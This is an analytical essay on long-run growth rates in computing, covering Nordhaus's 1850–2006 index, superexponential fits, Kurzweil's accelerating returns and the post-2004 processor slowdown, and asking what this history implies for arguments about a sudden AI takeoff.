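# Long-run growth in computing, and whether it has ever jumped by feeding on itself

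## Growth rates, jumps and feedback: what the question means

Computing has grown faster and for longer than almost any other technology. Moore's law, the best-known summary of that growth, is the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. Communication capacity and the amount of software have also grown for decades. People have used hardware, communication and software to improve those same technologies. For example, engineers lay out new chips on computers that run on older ones, and programmers write software with other software.

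Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to complete this feedback loop. An AI system able to do AI research could help build a better system, which could build a better one still. Capabilities might then rise from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or months, faster than institutions could respond. This is known as a sudden takeoff. Other researchers expect the loop to keep producing steady growth, as it mostly has so far. The history of computing is relevant to this dispute, but interpreting it requires some care with words like "exponential", "jump" and "feedback".

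### Growth rates and doubling times

The logarithmic growth rate of a quantity is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. Suppose the speed of the best computer rises from 100 units to 800 in six years. Its logarithm rises by ln 8, or 2.079, so the growth rate is 2.079 / 6 = 0.347 a year. A rate of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) means one doubling a year, so dividing 0.693 by the growth rate gives the doubling time, which here is two years. For slow growth, the logarithmic rate nearly equals the percentage growth rate, so 0.02 is about 2 percent a year. For fast growth, the two differ widely, and a logarithmic rate of 0.693 is growth of 100 percent a year.

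A quantity that grows at a constant logarithmic rate grows exponentially. Its rate never changes, but its curve steepens on an ordinary chart because each year adds more units than the year before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth (units added) from relative growth (percentage added). Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. A quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with twenty years for one that doubles every two years.

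### Three departures from a trend

Take a quantity that doubles every year. It can leave that path in several ways, and people often use "jump" for all of them.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Level jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Change of slope | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Superexponential growth | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

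A level jump is a sudden rise above the trend, after which growth may return to its old rate. In the table, the quantity jumps to four times its trend value in year 3, then doubles yearly as before, so it stays at four times the trend. A change of slope is a lasting change in the growth rate. In the table, the quantity quadruples every year from year 2, so the gap between it and the old trend keeps widening. Superexponential growth means the doubling time keeps shrinking. The quantity in the last row grows by a factor of 2, then 3, then 4 and so on, which shortens the doubling time from a year to under five months.

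Growth rates have changed fairly often in the history of technology. For example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI.

Someone in year 3 sees only one surprising number and cannot know which row it belongs to. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* handles this with a rule of thumb that keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new, faster one after two in a row.

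Whether growth looks like a jump also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses the example of world economic output over 10,000 years, which fits a single smooth superexponential curve, although on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks like a sudden explosion. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast". Much of the argument about AI takeoff is between people who would describe the same curve differently.

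### Measuring a jump in years

Comparing jumps in ship size with jumps in computing speed requires a common unit. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier a result arrived than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It reserves the word "robust" for clear breaks with a well-formed trend, since sparse or noisy data produce surprising points anyway.

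The result depends on the shape of the assumed trend. If the 600-unit record had been growing exponentially, starting from the same 2 units a year, the jump to 800 would be about 81 years instead of 95. The choice of trend can also determine whether there is a discontinuity. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships shows eleven moderate discontinuities against linear or exponential trends and none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly follow something else. It also subtracts the years that actually passed from the years of progress a jump represents, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

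Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also sets a higher bar for fast-growing technologies such as computing. In a technology that grows by 2 percent a year, a result ten years ahead of its time is about 22 percent above trend. In one that doubles every 18 months, a result ten years ahead is about a hundred times the trend level, and a result a hundred years ahead is about 10^20 times that level. A machine thirty times faster than expected would be remarkable, but it would still fall short of a moderate discontinuity. The lack of large discontinuities in a fast-growing technology is therefore weak evidence that its progress was smooth, and it helps to know the factor above trend as well as the years.

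### Feedback, and why it need not accelerate anything

A feedback loop is a process whose output raises its own rate of improvement. The simplest model of one is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, k is a constant, and p says how strongly the present level acts on that speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), and everything turns on whether p is below, at or above 1. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 18 months.

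| p | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18, 36, 72 | 1,534 years | linear, no feedback |
| 0.5 | 18, 25.5, 36 | 112 years | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 18, 18, 18 | 15 years | exponential |
| 1.15 | 18, 16.2, 14.6 | 9.8 years | infinite after 15 years |
| 2 | 18, 9, 4.5 | just under 3 years | infinite after 3 years |

When p is 0.5, feedback makes the technology improve much faster than it would without it, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, the feedback produces exponential growth, as compound interest does. A feedback loop can therefore run for decades and appear only as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

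*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a model from growth economics in which two parameters, λ and β, determine p. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If a fixed number of humans do the research, p is 1 − β, and growth must slow. If AI systems do the research, every gain in A, the efficiency with which they use their computers, also adds to the research workforce. p then becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β.

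This makes steady growth hard to interpret. It could come from a loop with p near 1, or equally from a weak loop plus ever more people and money from outside. For computer chips, the outside help was large. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while growing budgets and staff kept Moore's law going.

No one expects a real technology to reach infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares the infinities in growth models with those in theories of gravity, where they mark the point at which the theory stops applying. The equation also leaves out how long each round of feedback takes. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much this matters. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts that each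 neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Each round of improvement takes time, since better chips need new factories and better AI models need months of training. As long as rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, so growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course for a feedback loop in which every round brings the same percentage gain. Growth is exponential at first, accelerates while the rounds get shorter, settles into a faster exponential once they reach their minimum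 length, and levels off when the technology nears some limit. On a chart covering a long period, most of this would look like a change of slope.

### Acceleration that is not sudden

The row with p at 1.15 is worth working through, because forecasters have used curves of this kind. The first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take

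18 × (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1 ≈ 117 months

instead of the 180 months they would take at a constant pace. As the number of doublings grows without limit, 0.9^n shrinks to nothing and the total approaches 18 / 0.1 = 180 months. The formula has no sensible value after that date.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the widely read AI 2027 scenario, applied the 10 percent rule to the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, as one of several possible curves. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) pointed out that the date when this curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. An AI system that starts with nanosecond tasks would therefore reach infinity on the same date as one that starts with hour-long tasks. This is a good reason to distrust the end of the curve, but the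 early part may still fit. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced the forecast.

Growth accelerates slowly at first, with the rate climbing from 0.46 to 1.19 a year over the first ten doublings, which take almost a decade. Observers would notice the trend bending upwards and have years to discuss it. A doubling in less than a month comes only after more than fourteen years, when the technology is already about 270 million times better than at the start. If a physical limit or a minimum loop time intervenes before then, growth never becomes sudden. With p at 2, by contrast, monthly doublings arrive within three years. Superexponential growth is thus a weaker claim than sudden takeoff, and evidence that growth is superexponential is not yet evidence that a sudden takeoff will follow.

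### Good's claim and the record of computing

The idea of a sudden takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In his view, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

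In terms of the equation, this is an argument that a loop would exist, but it does not settle p. Even if a machine can design its successor, each further step may be so much harder that progress slows, a possibility Good overlooks when he writes "unquestionably". His claim is also comparative. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978 and explained "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Judging that claim requires knowing how fast progress has been in the past.

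Computing is the natural place to look, partly because its measurements go back so far and partly because computers already help to design better computers. Yudkowsky notes that by 2013 the largest desktop processors held over two billion transistors, more than engineers could arrange without computers. But humans remained part of that loop throughout, and their brains did not get any faster, so Yudkowsky concludes that past growth rates understate what quicker researchers could do. Sandberg doubts that historical trends can either support or refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting a trend assumes that the process is already under way. Both points have force, but the record can still show how fast improvements get harder to find, and whether automating part of the design work has ever visibly changed the growth rate.

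### What to ask of each case

To tell whether growth jumped, we need to know the trend before the event and decide what to measure. The choice of measure matters because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. For example, chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent improve exponentially.

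A self-reinforcing jump is an abrupt rise in level or growth rate caused mainly by a feedback loop. The usual alternative explanations are outside money and a one-time invention, and a rising curve alone cannot distinguish among the three. An invention tends to raise the level once, after which growth returns to its old rate. A surge of money should show up in budgets, and its effect should fade when they stop growing. If feedback is the cause, the improved technology should do more of the work of further improvement, and the next round should come sooner or bring a larger gain.

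*What ended it?* Growth may stop because ideas run out, because physics forbids more, because the feedback loop can't get any shorter, or because nobody will pay. The answer matters for AI because better researchers might overcome some of these limits but not others. The shape of the curve beforehand is a poor guide to when growth will stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The fit was good, but it failed from about 1970. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

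## Computing speed since 1850 and the break in the 1940s

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) provides the longest record of computing speed. It covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the desktop computers of 2006, and compares their speed with that of a person working by hand. Speed grew slowly until about 1944 and very fast afterwards. Some researchers see a break around 1944, while others see part of a smooth curve that had been steepening all along. The disagreement matters because a strong feedback loop would produce a steepening curve, whereas a new invention could produce a break without any feedback.

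### An index based on hand calculation

Nordhaus defines computer power as the number of standard calculations a device completes per second, and sets the speed of hand calculation at 1. Someone who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them has about one unit of computer power.

Nordhaus linked several tests because most early machines could only add, so no single test suits all 253 devices. For machines up to about 1944, he used addition time. For those from then until about 1975, he mainly used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation derived in the 1960s from experiments on many machines. The formula combines memory, word length (how many digits a machine handles at once), calculation time, and input and output time. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs. One of them, SPEC2000, includes chess, word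 processing and face recognition.

Small errors at each link in the index could add up over a trillion-fold range. As a check, a 1.7-gigahertz desktop computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. On this arithmetic alone, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The linked index gave 410 billion, so the links had introduced hardly any drift.

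The figures for machines built before 1945 are much weaker. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Some of the evidence comes from manufacturers. Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk using one was six times as fast as a clerk without one. Nordhaus also cites a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers and the American took 120, which suggests that mechanical calculators were not yet much faster than skilled people.

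### Slow growth, a break and a second acceleration

Between 1850 and 2006, computing speed rose about 2 trillion-fold compared with hand calculation. The number of calculations an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy rose 7 trillion-fold, and the number an hour's wage could buy rose 73 trillion-fold. These gains average 18 to 21 percent a year. (All of Nordhaus's growth rates are logarithmic.) Nearly all of the gain came after 1940, as the medians for each period show.

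| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a million calculations (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 17.8 | 91.6 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 25.7 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.00059 |
| 1980s | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 2.1 × 10^−8 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 1.4 × 10^−10 |

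Nordhaus prints the cost for the 1950s as $76.40, which would mean calculation became three times as expensive after the 1940s. This looks like a misprint in the exponent. His growth rates from the 1940s to the 1950s and from the 1950s to the 1960s both imply about $0.76, the value used in the table.

Nordhaus puts growth before the 1940s at around 3 percent a year, probably close to productivity growth in the whole economy. He also fitted a trend line to the logarithm of cost, allowing its slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The growth rates below are for calculations per dollar.

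| Period | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 61 | 14 months |

The growth rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. To date the break, Nordhaus used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate trend lines fit a series much better than one. The best-fitting year was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Computing had therefore been growing rapidly for about twenty years when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described his law in 1965. Nordhaus knows of no other good or service whose productivity has grown so much. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6 percent a year in the half-century after it was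 introduced, while the price of computer power fell by 47 percent a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

Nordhaus switches from addition time to broader measures in the same year as the break, but the switch probably did not create it. Addition time alone, which he could follow from 1900 to 1978, improved at nearly the same rate as the index. The number of cycles a machine completes per second, which doesn't depend on any benchmark, rose from 0.75 in the median device of 1900–1939 to 25,000 in the 1940s.

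The slowdown before 1985 is harder to explain. Nordhaus calls the 1970s the only slow period, with growth of "only 22 percent per year!", though his regression gives that rate for 1975–1985. He could not establish when the slowdown started or what caused it, but it appears in more than one dataset. *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of his study, relied heavily on figures compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that growth in that version was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, using a different dataset compiled by John McCallum, also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s and faster growth later.

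The size of the second acceleration is less certain than its existence. Nordhaus's benchmarks changed again in the mid-1980s, and his sample seems to have shifted from mainframes towards small personal computers. The median machine in his sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s. Nordhaus also compared his index with WorldBench, a benchmark for personal computers. Between 1992 and 2002, WorldBench performance per dollar grew by 52 percent a year, while his index grew by 62 percent. Even the lower figure is more than twice the rate of 1975–1985.

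### How large the jump was

The medians also allow a rough estimate of how many years of earlier progress the 1940s represent. Median speed rose from 17.8 in 1900–1939 to 1,670 in the 1940s, a factor of 94. The logarithm of 94 is 4.54. Speed had previously grown by 2.4 percent a year, and at that rate the gain would have taken

4.54 / 0.024 ≈ 189 years.

Judging by Nordhaus's growth rates, about 24 years separate the typical dates of the two groups of machines. Subtracting those 24 years leaves a discontinuity of about 165 years of progress at the earlier trend of 2.4 percent a year. If the earlier trend was 3 percent a year, it is about 127 years.

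The same calculation for cost gives a discontinuity of about 90 years, since the cost of a calculation fell 3.6-fold after falling by only 1.1 percent a year. This result is very sensitive to the earlier rate. If cost had been falling by 3 percent a year, the discontinuity would be only 18 years. All of these numbers are illustrations from sparse medians. AI Impacts' method instead uses successive records, and a median for the 1940s mixes the first electronic computers with much slower machines.

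In the 1940s, median speed was about 50 times what the earlier trend would have given, while the cost of a calculation was a little over a third of its trend value. Cost improved less because the new machines were extremely expensive as well as extremely fast. Speed made a large level jump, and its growth rate also changed. For price-performance, the change in growth rate mattered far more than the jump, because growth of around 45 percent a year produces a threefold gain in less than three years. Nordhaus's regression could not have detected a level jump, since its trend line can change slope but cannot have a gap.

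### Why it happened in the 1940s

The immediate cause was that relays and vacuum tubes replaced gear wheels. In a mechanical calculator, gear wheels have to turn for every digit. A relay is a switch in which an electromagnet moves a small metal arm, which takes a few thousandths of a second. A vacuum tube has no moving parts and can switch an electric current in about a millionth of a second. The relay machines in Nordhaus's sample date from 1939 to 1944 and the vacuum-tube machines from 1942 to 1961.

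Telegraph and telephone engineers had already used relays for decades, and radio had already created an industry that made vacuum tubes. The war brought customers who would pay almost any price for speed. The US Army financed ENIAC, completed at the end of 1945, to calculate artillery firing tables. British codebreakers began using Colossus, also built from vacuum tubes, in early 1944. Nordhaus adds that the stored-program concept, better software and eventually the transistor arrived in the same period, so several inventions contributed to what looks like a single break.

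There was very little computing power in 1944 to drive a feedback loop, and the engineers who designed ENIAC had no computer to help them. Nordhaus estimates that the United States had machines equivalent to about 0.001 units of computer power per hour worked in 1900, and about one unit by the middle of the century. At that level, all the calculating machines in the country added only about as much capacity as its workers would have had by calculating by hand.

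The feedback equation, dA/dt = kA^p, gives a second reason to doubt that the jump of the 1940s was self-reinforcing. Speed rose 94-fold while its growth rate went from 3 percent a year to the 47 percent that Nordhaus finds between the 1940s and the 1950s. If feedback alone had caused that acceleration, p would have to be about 1.6. With feedback that strong, speed growing at 47 percent a year would reach infinity in less than four years. Instead, growth stayed below 50 percent a year for two decades and then slowed down. The jump was therefore not self-reinforcing, and outside money and inventions borrowed from other industries explain it much better.

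### Why growth stayed fast

After a one-time invention, growth would normally return to its old rate. Computing speed instead kept growing at or near its new rate for the rest of the century, and feedback is a more serious candidate for explaining that sustained growth.

One possible feedback loop is that computers help design better computers, but this alone fits the timing badly. The median cost of a calculation fell about 16,000-fold between the 1950s and the 1980s, which gave designers far more computing power, yet the growth rate halved between 1945–1955 and 1975–1985. If nothing else had changed, that would put p slightly below 1. The growth rate then more than tripled around 1985, with no comparable jump in computing power just before. A weak loop may have operated throughout, but something else must account for the largest changes in the growth rate.

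In another loop, cheaper computing attracts more buyers, and their money pays for more research. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. This loop also fits the estimate, cited by Thorstad, that semiconductor research became far less productive per researcher while budgets grew. But it requires people to keep finding new uses for computers, so it depends partly on outside demand.

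Ideas can also build on one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a model in which inventors combine existing ideas into new designs, which can then be combined in turn. Progress is slow and halting at first, but as ideas accumulate it becomes sustained, and performance grows exponentially. The model also implies that effort hardly affects a field's rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in research budgets behind Moore's law unless much of the money was wasted.

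A simpler explanation, without a feedback loop, is that electronic switches left room for decades of improvement, whereas engineers could not make gears much smaller or faster. Nordhaus points out that the progress of the three decades before his study took place within one basic design, in which microprocessors descended from the Intel 4004 of 1971 run stored programs, an architecture dating from the 1940s. A single change of technology can therefore alter the growth rate for a very long time by moving engineers to a field where improvements are easier to find. The record to 2006 is not enough to distinguish this effect from a feedback loop with p close to 1. Nordhaus saw no sign at that point that the fast growth was ending.

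### Six long series and a steepening curve

Four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which specialises in the study of complex systems, read the record differently. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The data form six series:

- information storage per unit of volume, and per dollar
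- bandwidth, the amount of data a cable carries per second, and bandwidth per kilometre per dollar
- calculations per second, and calculations per second per dollar

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Storage runs from punched cards to optical disks, and computation from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Koh and Magee had estimated a yearly rate of improvement for each series, assuming the rate was constant. Nagy and colleagues tested that assumption. Like Koh and Magee, they kept only record-setting devices, those that beat all earlier ones, so they didn't have to track every device ever sold.

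Their model, with s for the parameter that determines the shape of the curve, is

y(t) = (1 + s(a + bt))^(1/s)

where y is performance, t is time, and a and b set the level and the pace. As s approaches 0 the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If s is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is negative, growth is faster. Differentiating the formula gives

dy/dt = b × y^(1−s)

which is the feedback equation again, with p equal to 1 − s. Testing whether s is negative is thus the same as testing whether p is greater than 1.

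In this model, the doubling time changes linearly, by 0.693 × s years each year. If s is −0.1, for example, the doubling time shortens by about 0.07 years every year. A doubling time that starts at seven years would then reach zero after roughly a century, at which point the curve becomes infinite.

The estimate of s was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Data points close together in time tend to miss the trend in the same direction, which would have made the result look more certain than it was, but the researchers had allowed for this. They therefore rejected constant exponential growth for storage, bandwidth and computation, and concluded that doubling times had been shrinking. The dates at which the curves became infinite were far too uncertain to mean anything.

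A p greater than 1 does not necessarily mean that the technologies were feeding on themselves. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive their curve from a process that contains no feedback. They assume that each innovation has many requirements, which people complete at random times, and that the innovation arrives when the last one is ready. They also assume that a technology's cost depends on the probability that the innovation would have arrived by that date. With many requirements, extreme value theory gives exactly the formula above, and s can be negative, zero or positive. The model is fairly abstract, but it shows that the shape of a growth curve doesn't identify its cause.

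### Hyperbola or two exponentials

Shrinking doubling times could also come from a single break of the kind Nordhaus described. A slow exponential followed by a fast one is faster than exponential overall, even though each part grows at a constant rate. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted two exponentials to each series, joined at a break whose year they estimated from the data. This model also fit all six series better than a single exponential did.

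The pair of exponentials scored slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The hyperbola scored slightly better for bandwidth. The differences were too small to decide between them. The competing curves nearly coincide over the period with data and diverge only when extended into the future.

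Nagy and colleagues nonetheless say they disagree with Nordhaus, and they do not interpret the breaks they found as technological revolutions. They argue that a model that allows two trends in a series will predict poorly, because a third could start at any time. They also quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a series.

These are good reasons not to forecast with a broken line, but they don't rule out a break. For computing speed, the date Nordhaus's test picked out matches a known change in the machinery, and the figures for cycles per second also support a break. A smooth hyperbola implies that growth keeps accelerating, but his data show three decades of slower growth between two bursts. The evidence for a break in storage and bandwidth is weaker, because neither has an obvious counterpart to the events of 1944.

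### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a curve between these two readings and a cause for it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic chart, the points curved upwards. Kurzweil described this as double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Under such growth, doubling times keep shrinking, but the curve never becomes infinite.

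In Kurzweil's account, computing has gone through five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another replaces it. He treats the changes of the 1940s as two of these transitions, with no special break.

Kurzweil explains the acceleration with two feedback loops: better methods help to create still better ones, and more effective computing attracts more resources. The equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, show how much each contributes. In the first version, computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

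dW/dt = cW

This is the feedback equation with p equal to 1, so it gives constant exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side by the resources spent on computing, which he assumes grow exponentially at a rate g:

dW/dt = c × e^(gt) × W

The solution is proportional to exp((c/g) × e^(gt)), a double exponential. All of the acceleration comes from the growth in resources, which Kurzweil models as a function of time, independent of how good computers are. Taken literally, the equations imply that computers improving computers produces steady growth, and that increasing amounts of money make it accelerate. The appendix also offers a version with a network effect, in which knowledge grows in proportion to W + W ln W. This version produces a double exponential without outside money, but Kurzweil gives little evidence for the extra term beyond the fact that it fits.

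Critics questioned the data as well as the theory. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that people had extended Moore's law far beyond its original assumptions about the cost of making chips. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer he had used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a $2,000 one that was thousands of times faster. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that this comparison doesn't address Tuomi's claim, which was that growth wasn't exponential in the strict sense of a constant rate. Kurzweil used the word loosely for any very fast growth, and his own double exponential isn't exponential in the strict sense either.

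The double exponential Kurzweil fitted implies doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. In the comparison by Nagy and colleagues, the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six series, though again not by enough to exclude it. Kurzweil's curve also predicted 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023. *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) defends the curve, but the best hardware it lists reached about 10^14, and only at low precision.

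### The pre-war data behind the disagreement

Jim Gray's Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), divides the record into three growth periods and differs from the accounts of Kurzweil and Nordhaus. Price-performance doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year since 1985, when chips began to hold very large numbers of components.

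| Source | Early doubling time | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 7 years (1890–1960) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 1 year (from 1985) |
| Kurzweil | 3 years (1910–1950) | 2 years (1950–1966) | 1 year (by 2001) |
| Nordhaus | over a century (before 1945) | 1.9 years (1945–1980) | 1.1 years (after 1980) |

The three estimates agree fairly well about the later periods but hardly at all about the earliest one. Much of the disagreement comes from where the first period ends. Gray's runs to 1960 and Kurzweil's to 1950, so both include early electronic computers, and averaging over the whole period hides the break. Ending the first period in 1945 gives almost no growth followed by a sudden acceleration.

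But the data differ too. In the Koh and Magee series, as extended by Muehlhauser and Rieber, AI Impacts found that calculations per dollar grew tenfold about every 20 years before the 1940s, or around 12 percent a year. That is well above anything Nordhaus finds, and the 2001 version of his study even showed price-performance falling. A rise to 45 percent could still fit a smooth curve if growth started at 12 percent, but it is much harder to explain without a break if growth started at 1 or 3 percent. According to AI Impacts, Koh and Magee's data and the data in Nordhaus's 2001 version both came largely from Moravec, so the two sets of measurements aren't independent. The disagreement depends on how each study treats a few dozen old calculators, whose speeds and prices nobody knows well.

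Not everyone accepts that growth has accelerated. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post, describes a "pure exponential" that the world wars and the Great Depression did not meaningfully interrupt. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also treats long-run improvement as exponential at a constant yearly rate, and lists both Nordhaus and Koh and Magee among its evidence. Nordhaus is an odd source to cite for a constant rate, because his regression shows growth rising from under 1 percent a year to 45 percent.

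New data can do more to settle the question than further study of old calculators. Doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2011 if the hyperbola is right, or stayed about the same if the pair of exponentials is. The slowdown of processors since 2004 fits neither pattern.

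## The slowdown of processors and supercomputers since 2004

Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, when price-performance was still growing by about 60 percent a year. By then, processor clock speeds had stopped rising. Over the next ten years, improvement slowed first in single processors, then in supercomputers and finally in the cost of computation, though by very different amounts.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

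*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) uses a version of Moore's law in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. More transistors do not by themselves make a processor faster, but for about thirty years smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this pattern in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling.

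The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, to 70 percent. C then falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the shorter distances allow f to rise to 1.43. Compared with before, each transistor uses

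0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.49

times as much power. Its area also falls to 0.49, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each about 40 percent faster, without getting any hotter.

This worked only as long as the voltage could fall. Lower voltages require transistors that switch on more easily, and such transistors leak more current when they are off. If engineers shrink a transistor without lowering the voltage, the product becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004 or 2005, while The Next Platform (2019), a trade publication, puts it between 2005 and 2007. In 2019 few processors ran much above 3.5 gigahertz, and 5 gigahertz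 was about the limit.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing in line with Moore's law, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Doubling the clock speed makes almost any program run about twice as fast, but doubling the number of cores does so only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

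### How much single processors slowed

John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook, *Computer Architecture*, have tracked how fast processors run a fixed set of programs. They give growth rates as ordinary percentages, while Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, so the table includes both.

| Period | Growth (percent a year) | Logarithmic growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
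| 1978–1986 | 25 | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52 | 0.42 | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23 | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12 | 0.11 | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 20 years |

The 1986 acceleration roughly coincides with the one Nordhaus found in the mid-1980s. Hennessy and Patterson credit it to a new style of processor with simpler instructions, which would be another invention with long-lasting effects. They attribute the 2003 slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the 2011 slowdown to the difficulty of dividing programs among cores, and the 2015 slowdown to the slowing of Moore's law.

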